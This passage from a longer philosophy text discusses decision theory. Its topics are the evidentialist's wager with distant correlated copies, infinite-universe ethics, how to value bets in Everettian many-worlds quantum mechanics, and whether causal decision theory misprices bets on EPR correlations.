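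Cooper and colleagues describe the grounds for one-boxing as causalist, "or perhaps pseudo-causalist". They distinguish their approach from theories such as FDT, in which a single decision affects both the act and the prediction. In theirs, you influence one or the other, depending on who you are. But the plans they set out to justify are the ones that look best when you condition on following them, as an evidentialist would. If the predictor read your genes at birth, a causal theorist planning at any later time would choose both boxes. Generalised generalised thirding recommends one box here only because it has you treat the reading of your genes as a place where you might now be choosing.

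## Do many distant copies change what an altruist should do?

If the universe is large enough, people who reason much as you do may already exist too far away for you to affect them, and some of them will face choices like yours. This makes no difference if you only want money for yourself, because you don't get the money in their boxes. But an altruist cares how they choose, because other people's lives may depend on it.

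MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues (2021), in *The Evidentialist's Wager*, replace the money in Newcomb's problem with medicine. Box A holds one dose of a cure for a fatal disease. Box B holds ten doses if the predictor, who is again right 99% of the time, foresaw that you would take it alone, and is otherwise empty. Under EDT, the expected number of lives saved is:

- one box: 0.99 × 10 = 9.9
- two boxes: 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 11 = 1.1

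Taking one box is therefore better by 8.8 lives. Under CDT, taking both is better by exactly one life, whatever box B holds.

Now suppose that N distant people face the same problem, each with her own boxes and predictor. Let d be the difference your choice makes to your credence that any one of them takes one box. It is 1 for an exact copy and close to 0 for someone only slightly like you. You expect each of them to save 8.8 more lives if she takes one box, so under EDT the advantage of taking one box yourself is

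8.8 × (1 + dN).

With a thousand exact copies, that is about 8,809 lives. Under CDT, you also expect these people to save some number of lives. But nothing you do affects that number, so you add it to both options, and taking both boxes is still better by one life. The two theories disagree for the same reason as in the case of the twin in the other room, but now there is no limit to the number of twins.

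### The wager

MacAskill and colleagues use this difference to argue that even someone who thinks CDT is probably right should usually act as EDT recommends. Their argument has four premises:

1. You are an altruist, and a life saved far away matters as much to you as one saved nearby.
2. You have some credence in EDT, since well-informed people still disagree about it.
3. When the theories conflict, you should consider how much is at stake on each, as well as how likely each is to be right.
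4. Your choice is correlated with the choices of enough other people.

The argument also works for FDT, which takes account of some of the same correlations.

A simple version of the third premise is to multiply the stakes on each theory by your credence in it. If your credence in CDT is c and the rest goes to EDT, you should take one box when

(1 − c) × 8.8 × (1 + dN) > c.

Suppose you are 90% confident in CDT. If no one else faces the problem, the left side is 0.88 and the right side is 0.9, so you should take both boxes. One exact copy raises the left side to 1.76, and three people with a d of 0.01 each would instead raise it to about 0.906. Both values exceed 0.9, so in either case you should take only one box.

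| Credence in CDT | Exact copies needed | People needed if d is 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 | 3 |
| 99% | 11 | 1,026 |
| 99.9% | 113 | 11,253 |

MacAskill and colleagues give 1,025 for the second row, the number that makes the two sides exactly equal. The numbers in the first row are so small because box B can hold ten times as much as box A. If box B could hold only two doses, EDT's advantage would be 0.96 lives per person, and it would take nine exact copies or 838 of the weakly correlated people to overturn a 90% credence in CDT.

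Either number is tiny compared with the possible population. MacAskill and colleagues cite an estimate that Earth alone could support 10¹⁶ human lives of normal length. They admit that reasonable people will disagree about how many of these people will face similar problems and how closely their choices will match yours.

A defender of the tickle defence might say that your choice is no evidence about your distant copies, because you already know what you want. Wilkinson (2022), in *Can an evidentialist be risk-averse?*, replies that your choice also shows you how you respond to what you want, and that people like you probably respond similarly. Horwich found the same gap in self-knowledge in the original defence.

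### Can you compare the stakes?

Weighing two theories against each other requires a common unit, which moral theories often lack. If you are torn between maximising welfare and following a rule against killing, neither theory determines how many lives a breach of the rule is worth. MacAskill and colleagues think EDT and CDT are easier to compare because both multiply the value of each outcome by a probability and differ only in which probability they use. A life can therefore have the same value in both.

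They consider the objection that this scale is unfair to CDT. Suppose you compare total and average utilitarianism by assuming that they have equal stakes in a world with one person. In a world with a billion people, an extra unit of welfare for everyone then matters a billion times more on the total view than on the average view, so the total view nearly always wins.

They reply with a case in which a correlated agent lowers the stakes for EDT. Box A holds $10,000 for a good charity and box B may hold $20,000. Your evil twin, whose choice always matches yours, faces the same problem with half the money, and each dollar he gives to his anti-charity cancels out a dollar given to your charity. Under EDT, the advantage of taking one box falls from $9,600 without the twin to $4,800 with him, while CDT still values taking both boxes at $10,000 more.

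This shows that the scale doesn't automatically favour EDT. But MacAskill and colleagues think such cases are rare, so for anyone who accepts their fourth premise, EDT nearly always wins. A causal theorist could avoid this by rescaling the theories so that they have equal stakes in every decision. You would then always follow the theory you thought more likely, however little it had at stake before the rescaling.

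### Should you hedge between theories?

That consequence is hard to accept in another of their examples. A transparent box holds a stick of gum, and an opaque box holds a million doses of the cure only if the predictor foresaw that you would leave the gum. Many people who lean towards CDT would still leave it. In a second version, the transparent box holds a million doses, and the opaque box holds another million and the gum only if she foresaw that you would take the opaque box alone. Here, taking both boxes seems right. EDT recommends taking one box in both versions and CDT recommends taking two, so someone with both intuitions isn't consistently following either theory. MacAskill and colleagues also report a survey in which people took one box more often when more was at stake for EDT than for CDT.

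They offer another argument that doesn't depend on large stakes. Suppose the transparent box is empty and you know it. Under CDT, you have no reason to prefer either option, while under EDT you should take only the opaque box. Even if you are 90% confident in CDT, you lose nothing by taking one box. But someone who always follows her favourite theory could also take one box without weighing stakes, by using the other theory only to break ties.

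Hedging between decision theories also faces a regress. If you should be unsure which theory is right, you should presumably be unsure whether to hedge, and then unsure how to handle that uncertainty. MacAskill and colleagues do not solve this problem. They defend only the claim that if you should hedge, you should generally do what EDT recommends.

Even someone who hedges may not want a tiny doubt to decide everything. If one in a million of those 10¹⁶ people faces a problem like yours, with a d of 0.01, then a credence of about one in a billion in EDT is enough to make you take one box. Bostrom (2011) calls a related difficulty the *fanaticism problem* in *Infinite Ethics*. He discusses a rule that always puts infinite goods first, under which you should let a million human species be destroyed for a 0.00000000000001% greater chance of an infinite good.

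MacAskill and colleagues' hedging principle applies only when your credences in the theories "aren't very different", which would exclude a credence of one in a billion. But multiplying stakes by credences includes no such limit, and any particular cut-off would be arbitrary. The wager is therefore most convincing to someone who already takes EDT seriously. With 10% credence in EDT, a person doesn't need astronomical numbers to be persuaded. Someone practically certain of CDT can fairly object that the wager depends entirely on such numbers.

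### People who choose or want the opposite

Some distant people may tend to take both boxes when you take one. If they are as numerous as the people who tend to choose as you do (including you), the effects cancel out. EDT is then indifferent, and the choice depends on CDT. If they outnumber the people who choose as you do, EDT recommends taking both boxes.

MacAskill and colleagues think that an exact balance would be a striking coincidence, and that you should expect more people to choose as you do unless you have reason to think you are special. Wilkinson also argues from experience. You know many people who reason roughly as you do, but probably no one whose choices are reliably the opposite of yours. This is reasonable evidence that d is positive on average, but much weaker evidence about how large it is. With enough people, though, even a very small correlation matters.

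Other distant people may reason as you do but care about different things. In *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, Oesterheld proposes that you take their values into account, because this makes it more likely that they are doing the same for yours. In *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, Treutlein (2023) treats this as a bargaining problem between people who can never communicate.

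One of his models assumes that the value a person produces for a goal is the square root of the resources she spends on it. Suppose there are two equally common kinds of people with different goals, each person has one unit of resources, and both kinds care about what happens everywhere. If everyone spends everything on her own goal, each goal gets a value of 1 from half the people and nothing from the rest, an average of 0.5 per person. If everyone divides her resources equally between the two goals, each goal gets √0.5, or about 0.71, from every person, which is about 41% better for both kinds.

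Under EDT, you should share if doing so is strong enough evidence that the others share. Under CDT, you should spend everything on your own goal, because sharing's only effect on that goal is to reduce your contribution from 1 to 0.71. Armstrong observes in *Anthropic decision theory* (2011) that it would also be foolish to cooperate with a causal theorist, since she wouldn't cooperate in return. He adds that a common ancestor of the people involved would want them all to cooperate. That ancestor could be a causal theorist, because she could influence both sides, but people on unconnected planets have no such ancestor.

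These bargains are also fragile in Treutlein's model. In the square-root case, halving your credence that a distant person has the other goal cuts the gains to roughly a quarter of their size. Everyone also has to settle on the same compromise without discussing it, and a smaller group can sometimes do better by leaving the bargain.

Distant copies may also affect how much risk an evidentialist should take. In an example from Wilkinson, you can save one person for certain or spin a roulette wheel that gives you a 1/37 chance of saving 38. The gamble saves slightly more people on average, but many people would choose the certain rescue. If a million exact copies face the same choice with separate wheels, then under EDT you compare a million certain rescues with a million spins. The spins have a more than 99.99% chance of saving more people in total, so even a fairly cautious evidentialist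 should gamble.

With any finite number of copies, someone sufficiently averse to risk can still refuse the gamble. Wilkinson argues that with infinitely many copies she can't, because the gamble is then certain to have the better outcome. He takes this as an argument for risk neutrality in moral decisions or, for anyone who finds that implausible, against EDT. Under CDT, her choice affects only one wheel, so this argument gives her no reason to gamble.

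### What if the universe is infinite?

Several leading cosmological theories imply that the universe is infinite, and it would then contain infinitely many happy people and infinitely many unhappy ones. Bostrom points out that this threatens any moral theory on which you should maximise total value. Saving a drowning child would add a finite amount of good to an infinite amount, which in ordinary arithmetic doesn't change the total. Saving her and letting her drown would therefore be equally good. Bostrom calls this problem *infinitarian paralysis*.

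Switching to EDT doesn't help. If you take one box, infinitely many copies of you probably save ten people each, and if you take both, they probably save one each. The number of people saved is the same infinity either way.

CDT seems to handle an infinite universe better, since you can probably affect only a finite part of it. But Lewis's formula assigns values to whole worlds, and holding the distant parts fixed does not make a world's total value any better defined. To avoid paralysis, you have to count only the changes your act makes. Bostrom objects that you would then have a duty to save a child even though doing so would not make the world better. He also points out that current physics might be wrong. Even a tiny credence that you can affect infinitely many people by a significant amount can make the expected value of your changes undefined too.

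The first objection counts against using total value as the measure. Saving the child is better for her and need not be worse for anyone, so a measure on which this is no improvement is a bad measure. MacAskill and colleagues consider a different way of adding up value, which Frank Arntzenius adapted from Peter Vallentyne and Shelly Kagan. On this approach, one act is better than another if, as a region around the agent grows, the act's expected value within the region is higher at every size beyond a certain point.

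Both decision theories can use this rule. Under CDT, taking both boxes is better by one life in every region large enough to include the people you might save. Under EDT, taking one box is better, by an amount that grows with the region. Each theory gives the same advice as in a finite universe, so the paralysis comes from adding up value, not from the decision theory. Bostrom similarly argues that aggregative ethics can't leave the problem to decision theory, because the claim that value adds up created the problem.

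A drawback of the repair is that the value of a world now depends on where people are. Suppose every large region around you contains two happy people for each unhappy one. You could rearrange the same infinite population so that every large region contains two unhappy people for each happy one. Under the rule, the second world is worse, although nobody in it is worse off.

Bostrom also considers measuring the average value per unit of space. A causal theorist with finite influence cannot change this average, but an evidentialist can if saving a child is evidence that copies of her spread throughout the universe are saving children too. Bostrom adds that a causal theorist could reach the same result by adopting the moral principle that she should judge an act by what all her copies would achieve by doing it.

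As the region grows, EDT's stakes increase without limit, so any credence in EDT above zero eventually outweighs the one life at stake under CDT. The wager then no longer depends on the number of copies or on how confident you are in CDT. MacAskill and colleagues treat this as an extension of their argument to infinite worlds. But they had recommended hedging only between theories with fairly similar credences, and a causal theorist whose credence in EDT is one in a trillion has good reason to insist on that restriction.

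## How can one act be better than another if every outcome happens in some branch?

A distant copy of you lives her own life whatever you do. The many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics implies that you will also have closer copies, because your future contains many people who remember being you.

Quantum mechanics is the physical theory of atoms and smaller things. It describes an electron by a *state*, which can be a combination of two conditions, such as "spin up" and "spin down". The Schrödinger equation describes how states change over time, without any randomness. But textbooks add a separate rule that when someone measures the electron's spin, its state "collapses" at random to up or down. Each part of the combination has a number called its amplitude, and under the Born rule, the probability of that result is the square of the amplitude's size.

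In 1957, the physicist Hugh Everett proposed dropping the collapse. A measuring device is made of atoms, so the equation should apply to it too. Measuring the electron then leaves the device in a combination of "shows up" and "shows down", and anyone who looks at it ends up in a combination of "sees up" and "sees down". Each part of the combination contains a person who sees one result, so nobody sees a blur of the two. Traces of the result quickly spread to the air, the walls and everything else nearby. After this process, called *decoherence*, the two parts no longer affect each other in practice. Each part is a *branch* that looks like an ordinary world, and the person who made the measurement has a *successor* in each. The *weight* of a branch is its squared amplitude, which equals the textbook probability of that result. The weights of all the branches add up to 1.

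Everett's branching universe is different from one with an open future. *Three kinds of branching universe* (Wallace 2005) contrasts a universe that literally splits into copies with one in which the past doesn't determine the future. If a coin toss is truly random, several futures are possible, but only one will happen and you don't know which. In Everett's universe they all happen, and someone who knew the whole quantum state could work out every branch in advance.

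### A bet with nothing to be uncertain about

Suppose a device is about to measure an electron, and "up" has a weight of 0.2. You can pay $3 for a bet that returns $10 if the device shows "up":

| | Up (weight 0.2) | Down (weight 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Take the bet | $7 | −$3 |
| Refuse | $0 | $0 |

First suppose that only one result will happen, and that up has a chance of 0.2. If you know the chances, you have only one dependency hypothesis, K, which gives the bet a 0.2 chance of winning $7 and a 0.8 chance of losing $3. Lewis's formula then reduces to V(A & K), which is an average over the worlds in which you win and those in which you lose, so the bet is worth 0.2 × $7 − 0.8 × $3 = −$1.

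In Everett's universe, you also have only one dependency hypothesis, namely that if you took the bet, one successor would be $7 richer and another would be $3 poorer. A "world" in Lewis's formula is a complete history, and every complete history in which you take the bet contains both successors, so there are no separate outcomes to average. The formula implies only that the bet is worth whatever the whole set of branches is worth to you. EDT gives the same answer, since V(A & K) equals V(A) when you are certain of K. Neither theory gives the bet a value until you have some way of valuing a set of branches.

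The bet is worth −$1 if you use the branch weights, as before, but 0.5 × $7 − 0.5 × $3 = $2 if you count the two branches equally. Counting has some appeal because the two successors are equally real.

### Must your preferences follow weight?

The physicist David Deutsch argued in 1999 that a rational person has to go by weight, and Wallace later revised his argument. Greaves (2003), in *Understanding Deutsch's Probability in a Deterministic Multiverse*, identifies three kinds of assumption behind it:

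- *Ordinary principles of preference.* If you prefer A to B and B to C, for example, you should prefer A to C. An act that leaves some successors better off and none worse off is at least as good as the alternative.
- *Physicality.* If two descriptions pick out the same physical situation, you should value them equally.
- *Measurement neutrality.* If two bets involve the same initial state, the same measured quantity and the same prizes, it shouldn't matter to you how the device carries out the measurement.

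Applied to the $3 bet, the argument goes like this:

1. Start with two branches of equal weight. You can win $10 on up or $10 on down. Suppose that after paying the prize, a machine erases every trace of which result occurred. Both bets then leave one branch of weight 0.5 with the money and one without. You should value them equally, so the two branches must count equally.
2. By the same reasoning, if there are five branches of weight 0.2, each counts for one fifth.
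3. Now let the device measure the electron by way of a second system, so that "down" comes out as four branches of weight 0.2. One of five equal branches wins the $10, so the bet is worth $10/5 − $3 = −$1.
4. The device has still measured the electron's spin. By measurement neutrality, the bet is also worth −$1 if the device measures the spin directly and leaves only two branches.

Someone who counts branches can accept everything up to the last step. She thinks the bet is worth −$1 when there are five branches and $2 when there are two, so she cares how the device works. Greaves doesn't think measurement neutrality can refute her. In Everett's universe a measurement is just another physical process, and it isn't obviously unreasonable to care how many successors you have or what proportion of them win. Wallace proved that measurement neutrality is equivalent to indifference between any two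 bets that give each prize the same total weight. Anyone who doubts that weight is what matters therefore has just as much reason to doubt measurement neutrality.

A better argument against counting is that there is no definite number of branches. Decoherence doesn't separate branches sharply, and how finely to divide the quantum state is partly arbitrary. Many of the interactions that cause branching also involve position, which varies continuously. Dividing the state slightly differently can enormously change the number of branches in which the device shows "up", while hardly changing their total weight. The figure of $2 came from pretending that there were exactly two branches.

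Greaves therefore accepts the Born rule as a guide to action without relying on Deutsch's proof. The rule's only intuitive rival turns out to make no sense, and it is very hard to think of another systematic rule that depends only on the physics. She is willing to treat the Born rule as more or less basic.

### Why copying people is not enough

Wallace asks which features of quantum mechanics the argument needs. In an unpublished paper, which he warns readers he may no longer endorse, he compares three imaginary kinds of universe.

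A *minimal* branching universe splits into copies, and there is nothing more to say about the branches than which came from which. This is like ordinary duplication on a large scale. The erasure argument still works, so the branches of any single split must count equally. But this leads to a contradiction when splits follow one another. Consider a ticket that pays $6 on heads in two situations:

- A coin toss splits the world into heads and tails, and a moment later another toss splits only the heads branch. Heads counts for one half at the first split, so the ticket is worth $3.
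- A single event splits the world three ways, and two of the three branches are heads branches. Heads counts for two thirds, so the ticket is worth $4.

The prize arrives after all the splitting. Once the machine has erased the irrelevant details, both situations contain two people with $6 and one without, so the situations are identical from then on. You should therefore value the ticket equally in both, but you can't. Wallace concludes that if such a universe split often, no way of choosing would satisfy all his principles.

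Wallace's proof assumes that you don't care about splitting for its own sake. Someone who wants as many successors as possible could reject that assumption. Wallace says this loophole can be closed, but leaves the proof to the reader. He points out that such a person would have to keep track of every splitting event her act might lead to, until the end of the universe.

In a *weighted* branching universe, each branch has a number, its weight, which equals the sum of the weights of the branches it later splits into. This removes the contradiction, because three branches with weights of 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2 are physically different from three with weights of 1/3, so the ticket can have a different value in each case. But it is unclear why anyone should care about these weights. Wallace imagines a meter that shows the weight of your own branch. The reading would have no effect on your health, friendships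 or bank balance. If none of your successors will care about it, it seems odd for you to care now.

Quantum mechanics describes an *emergent* branching universe, meaning that branches are an approximate description of something deeper. You can describe the branches more and more finely until, at some vague point, the description stops being useful. Since there is no finest description, there is no number of successors for you to care about. The meter is impossible too, because weights belong to events rather than to individual people. "Your branch" might mean everything in which the device shows "up", or only the part in which a particular air molecule is also in a particular place, and these have different weights.

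This removes the puzzle about the meter, but you might still wonder why the weight of the event "my successor loses $3" should determine how much it matters. The comparison is better at explaining why conclusions about laboratory duplicates don't carry over to quantum branches, because you can count Dr. Evil and Dup, and they have no weights of their own.

### Caring about successors or wondering which one you are

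The philosopher Simon Saunders thinks you should feel uncertain before a measurement even if you know all the physics. You can't expect to see both results at once, so he says you should expect to see one without knowing which. Greaves replies that you can be uncertain only if there is a fact you don't know. You know that one successor will see "up" and another will see "down", so she thinks you should expect to see each result, though not both together.

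Greaves replaces uncertainty with a *measure of care*. Derek Parfit argued that what matters in survival is that there will be later people who are connected to you in the right way. If there will be several, you have the same reason to care about each. Suppose you hate olives and someone asks you to sign a form. If you sign, your "up" successor will have to eat olives and your "down" successor will get chocolate. If you don't, neither will eat anything. You know what will happen either way, but you still have to decide how to balance one successor's interests against the other's. If the olives are as bad as the chocolate is good, Greaves would have you sign only when "down" has more than half the weight.

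This supplies what was missing from Lewis's formula. If w(b) is the weight of branch b and v(A, b) is how good things are there if you do A, then

V(A & K) = Σ w(b) × v(A, b).

The weights do the work of probabilities without measuring anyone's ignorance, and the $3 bet is worth −$1.

Sebens and Carroll (2015), in *Self-Locating Uncertainty and the Origin of Probability in Everettian Quantum Mechanics*, agree that there is nothing to be uncertain about before the measurement, but argue that uncertainty arises just after it. Decoherence in a realistic device takes less than 10⁻²⁰ seconds, whereas a thought takes tens of milliseconds, so for a moment you have branched but don't yet know the result. Even if you know the whole quantum state, you can't tell which successor you are.

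To work out what your credences should be at that moment, they assume that your credence about what a device shows shouldn't depend on what happens elsewhere. Suppose that up and down have equal weights. One display shows the result, and another shows a heart for up and a diamond for down. Compare this with a setup in which the second display shows a diamond for up and a heart for down.

1. The rewiring changes nothing about you and the first display, so your credence in "down" must be the same in both setups.
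2. If you consider only yourself and the second display, the two setups are also the same, because a heart has weight 0.5 in each. So your credence in a heart must be the same in both.
3. In the original setup, the heart goes with up. In the rewired one, it goes with down.
4. So your credence in "up" in the original setup equals your credence in a heart, which equals your credence in "down". Both must be 1/2.

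With unequal weights, they divide the larger branch into equal parts, much as Deutsch did, and again get the Born rule.

Counting branches violates their assumption. Suppose a colleague measures a second particle, but only in the branch where yours was up. There are now two branches with "up" and one with "down", so if you count branches, your credence in "up" rises from 1/2 to 2/3, even though nothing has happened to you or your device. Someone could then sell you one bet before the colleague's measurement and another after it that together lose money in every branch, like the pair Hitchcock designed for Sleeping Beauty. Sebens and Carroll rely on the irrelevance of the colleague's particle rather than on this betting argument, because they think a reasonable person in Dr. Evil's position could also accept a losing set of bets. They also show that a stronger version of their assumption requires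 you to give equal credence to being each of your exact duplicates within a single branch, so they can agree with Elga about Dr. Evil without counting quantum branches.

Before they look at the device, all your successors will have a credence of 0.2 that they won the $3 bet. They will value the bet at −$1 and wish you had refused it. Sebens and Carroll suggest that you should make the choice your successors will then wish you had made. They admit that this needs a defence. It also works only if each successor cares just about her own branch, since someone who cared about the average wealth of all the successors might judge the bet differently.

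The link matters especially to a causal theorist, because Lewis's formula uses the beliefs and values she has when she chooses, and at that time she has no uncertainty about the result. Sebens and Carroll themselves think that the usual principles linking present choices to later ones wrongly classify some people who expect to be duplicated as irrational. Greaves's account doesn't need the link. She accepts that the argument from later uncertainty reaches the right answer, but thinks it hides the reason. On her view, you should refuse the bet because you care more about the successors who would lose, not because they will briefly wonder who they are.

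### Should you care less about someone with a low weight?

Price (2008), in *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, doesn't think rationality requires either of these approaches. He imagines that a shark has bitten off his right leg at Bondi Beach. Surgeons offer to copy his left leg and attach the copy, with a small risk that something will go wrong, and he agrees. Then he learns that they will actually copy his whole body, take the leg they need from the copy, and leave the copy to wake up without it in another ward. He is now much less happy to go ahead, and learning that the other ward is in a branch with a very low weight doesn't help.

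In an ordinary gamble, you can largely ignore an unlikely victim because you are confident that he will never exist. In Everett's universe he does exist, so you need another reason to ignore him. Greaves suggests that although a low-weight successor is as real as any other, there is *less of* him. Price can't see why it should matter how much of someone there is if he is real and in pain.

He also thinks that choosing for many successors is like dividing goods among a group, where adding up benefits can seem unfair. Suppose you can leave $1,000 to each of your seven children, or $1,100 to six of them and $1,000 to the seventh. The unequal will leaves six children better off and none worse off, but many people would still prefer the equal one. Someone might feel the same about her successors, and so reject even the principle of dominance. Or she might enjoy lotteries more than she does now,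 because a small loss for most of her successors would guarantee that one of them wins the jackpot. On this view, even the $3 bet could be reasonable.

At a conference in 2007, Greaves replied that your successors are all you, whereas your children are separate people. Price answered that decision theory is about what you care about when you choose, whether or not the people who benefit are you. For example, a parent has preferences about how her children share their inheritance, even though she will be dead when they receive it.

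Wallace has a more useful reply to a similar objection from Elga, who pointed out that you might want some successors to become physicists and others musicians. Suppose you have one piece of chocolate and would rather toss a coin than choose which friend gets it. Preferring the toss doesn't violate dominance if getting chocolate by a fair toss is a different outcome from getting it through favouritism. Similarly, you could describe a child's outcome as "gets $1,000 while the others get more". But if the value of one branch depends on what happens in the others, you can't value each branch separately and add up the results, which Deutsch's conclusion requires. Wallace thinks preferences like Elga's matter only in contrived cases. That may be true of physicists and musicians, but a concern for fairness could affect your choice in any bet with unequal results.

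Another common defence is that nobody can explain why ordinary chances should guide us either. David Papineau made this point in 1996, and thought Everettians could simply stipulate that weights guide choice. Price denies that the cases are alike. Part of having a credence is using it to decide what to do when you don't know what will happen. Weight is a quantity in physics, so we need a further argument to connect it with choice.

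None of this refutes CDT, which doesn't determine what an agent should value, so a causal theorist can side with Greaves or with Price. But CDT offers her less guidance when the world branches. If only one result will happen, the formula alone implies that the bet is worth −$1. If both will happen, it implies this only if she has already decided to value her successors by weight.

### Can you have evidence for a theory on which everything happens?

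A related objection is that if every possible result occurs in some branch, no result could be evidence for the theory. Jeffrey Barrett worried that such a theory could be true even though we would have no empirical reason to accept it.

Sebens and Carroll answer with an example. Alice knows that a particle's "up" weight is either 0.9 or 0.1, and considers the two equally likely. After the device has measured it but before she looks, her credence that the result was up is 0.9 if the first hypothesis is true and 0.1 if the second is. If she then sees "up", her credence in the first hypothesis should rise to

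(0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.9.

But on both hypotheses, one of her successors was certain to see "up". She seems to have learned only that she is that successor, which is a fact about where she is, not about what the universe is like. Sebens and Carroll reply that learning where you are can be evidence about what the universe is like, though they acknowledge that some philosophers disagree.

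Greaves uses an argument about bets instead. Suppose your measure of care determines the odds at which you bet before the measurement. If you then change your beliefs in any way other than the standard one, someone can offer you bets that lose money in every branch. She concedes that this argument doesn't work against someone who thinks the result is irrelevant and doesn't change their beliefs at all.

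Some observers will also get results that badly mislead them about the weights. Wallace thinks we needn't worry about them, because rational agents don't care what happens at very low weights. Price denies that rationality requires this indifference. On Greaves's account, too, the evidence for the theory depends on the same claim about weight as the advice to refuse the bet. Sebens and Carroll's account does better here, because the observer really is uncertain when she looks at the result.

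### Is every option chosen as well?

Greaves thinks there is still a point in deciding whether to take a bet, even if everything that can happen does happen. In her view, the objection that some successor will take the bet and another will refuse it confuses the results of a bet with the choice of a bet. All the measurement's results will occur, but this doesn't mean that you both take the bet and refuse it. If you refuse, every branch that the measurement produces contains a successor who refused and kept her $3.

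You could make both choices happen by letting another quantum device decide for you. If the device makes you take the bet in branches with half the total weight, the weighted average value of using it is 0.5 × (−$1) + 0.5 × $0 = −$0.50. Refusing outright is better because it is worth $0, so it still matters whether you decide for yourself or use the device.

Deliberation might also cause branching without any device. If your reasons are finely balanced, a tiny quantum event in your brain could tip them one way in some branches and the other way in others. Your successors would already be in separate branches by the time either acted, so under CDT each should evaluate her own act by what it leads to later in her own branch. Weighting her later branches, each would end up $1 worse off on average by taking the bet than by refusing it. The earlier quantum state determined the weights with which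 you would accept and refuse, which raises the old difficulty about deterministic laws. That difficulty would arise even if there were only one branch.

Price raises a version of the worry that is harder to answer. However firmly you intend to refuse the bet, there is a very small chance that something will go wrong and you will take it. In Everett's universe, some of your successors will therefore take it, just as some would have refused if you had decided to take it. Price asks what it then means to make an effective choice, unless someone can justify treating weights as probabilities.

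An Everettian can reply that your decision greatly affects the weights of the branches. If you decide to refuse, nearly all the weight goes to branches in which you refuse. This reply works only if weight matters, but the alternative is worse. Price describes a view on which every outcome with a weight above zero matters in the same way, however small its weight. If each outcome happens in at least some low-weight branch whatever you decide, that view gives you no reason to decide one way or the other. This is a strong reason not to ignore weight altogether, though it doesn't prove that you should value branches in exact proportion to their weights.

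Lewis faced a similar charge because he believed that every possible world exists and is as real as ours. Critics objected that the total amount of good and evil across all the worlds is then the same whatever anyone does, which threatens the same paralysis as an infinite universe. Lewis answered in *On the Plurality of Worlds* (1986) that we don't care impartially about all possible people. We care about people in our own world, and our acts make a difference to them. He thought only a completely universal ethics would lead to indifference, and he considered such an ethics an invention of philosophers.

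His answer works for branches that split off before you choose. You can't affect the people there, so under CDT you hold their lives fixed, as you do for distant copies. The answer fails for branches that come after your choice, because Lewis's worlds are causally isolated from one another, while your decision about the bet affects all of these branches, including those where a successor is $3 poorer. You can't dismiss her as an inhabitant of another world, so you still have to decide how much her loss matters.

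## Do entangled particles set causal theory against quantum statistics?

Many-worlds theory is only one account of what explains the quantum statistics, and on most others each measurement has a single result. Arif Ahmed, who devised the bets on the laws of nature, and Adam Caulton have argued that on some of these accounts, CDT recommends betting against results that physicists have confirmed many times. Their argument concerns pairs of *entangled* particles, which quantum mechanics describes with a single joint state.

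A source sends two entangled particles in opposite directions, one to detector A and one to detector B. Each detector has a switch with three settings and shows "yes" or "no" when its particle arrives. Over many runs, experimenters find that:

- If the switches are on the same setting, the detectors always match.
- If they are on different settings, the detectors match in 25% of runs and differ in 75%.
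- Each detector, considered alone, shows "yes" half the time, whatever the settings.

These are called *EPR correlations*, after Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen, who raised the puzzle behind them in 1935.

### Why shared instructions can't explain it

The online essay *Bell's Theorem* sets out an obvious explanation for the perfect matches. If you can tell from one detector exactly what the other will show, and nothing you do at the first affects the second, the second detector's answer must have been fixed in advance. Both particles would then carry the same list of answers, such as yes–yes–no for settings 1, 2 and 3.

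John Bell proved in 1964 that explanations of this kind fail. In this experiment, each list gives one of two answers for each of three settings, so at least two settings must share an answer. If the experimenters choose at random among the three pairs of settings (1 and 2, 1 and 3, 2 and 3), the detectors should therefore match at least a third of the time, but they match only a quarter of the time.

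This reasoning assumes that the lists don't vary with the settings the experimenters are about to choose. If they did, the source could produce the right figures by sending lists that differ on settings 1 and 2 three times out of four whenever the experimenters were going to use those two settings.

### Correlations without causes

Ahmed and Caulton (2014), in *Causal Decision Theory and EPR correlations*, consider eight hypotheses about the experiment. Some involve a real influence, such as one that travels between the detectors faster than light, or one that runs backwards in time from the experimenter's choice to the particles. CDT can count these like any other influence. Ahmed and Caulton think it goes wrong on three hypotheses that include a correlation but no such influence:

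- *Correlated instructions*: the particles carry lists that are correlated with the settings the experimenter will choose, although her choice doesn't influence them.
- *Correlated readings*: the reading at one detector is correlated with the reading at the other, and no cause connects them.
- *Distant settings*: the reading at one detector is correlated with the setting of the other, again without any causal connection.

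People have serious reasons to consider such hypotheses. A faster-than-light influence is hard to reconcile with relativity. Also, nobody can use the correlations to send a message, because each detector shows "yes" half the time whatever happens at the other.

### A bet on whether the detectors match

Ahmed and Caulton's simplest bet has both switches on the same setting. For z dollars, you can buy a ticket that pays $1 if the detectors match. They always do, so EDT values the ticket at 1 − z. If x is the credence in a match that CDT tells you to use, CDT values it at

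x(1 − z) + (1 − x)(−z) = x − z.

If x is less than 1, CDT requires you to refuse a guaranteed profit at some price between x and $1. A causal theorist could make this mistake by treating the readings as unconnected, like two fair coins, which match only half the time. She can avoid it by setting x to 1, but another bet is designed to make her choose badly if she does.

Schwarz, in *Betting on collapse (EDC, ch.6)*, gives a simple version from Ahmed's 2014 book. You choose one of the three pairs of different settings, then bet on the result:

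| | Detectors match | Detectors differ |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on "same" | $2 | $0 |
| Bet on "different" | $0 | $1 |

Whichever pair you choose, the detectors match 25% of the time. EDT therefore gives:

- "same": 0.25 × $2 + 0.75 × $0 = $0.50
- "different": 0.25 × $0 + 0.75 × $1 = $0.75

Now suppose you are a causal theorist who believes in correlated instructions. Your choice of settings is evidence about the lists, but it doesn't influence them, so you use the credences you had before choosing. If you consider all eight possible lists equally likely, any two settings have the same answer on half of them. CDT then gives:

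- "same": 0.5 × $2 + 0.5 × $0 = $1.00
- "different": 0.5 × $0 + 0.5 × $1 = $0.50

So you bet on "same", and earn an average of $0.50 a run when you could have had $0.75.

CDT always permits some bet on "same", whatever your credences in the lists. Let q be your credence in a match for the pair of settings you think least likely to match. The best bet on "different" is then worth 1 − q. Since every list produces at least one match, your credences in a match for the other two pairs add up to at least 1 − q, so at least one of them is (1 − q)/2 or more. With a $2 prize, a bet on "same" for that pair is also worth at least 1 − q. If the prize rises to $2.10, CDT requires a bet on "same".

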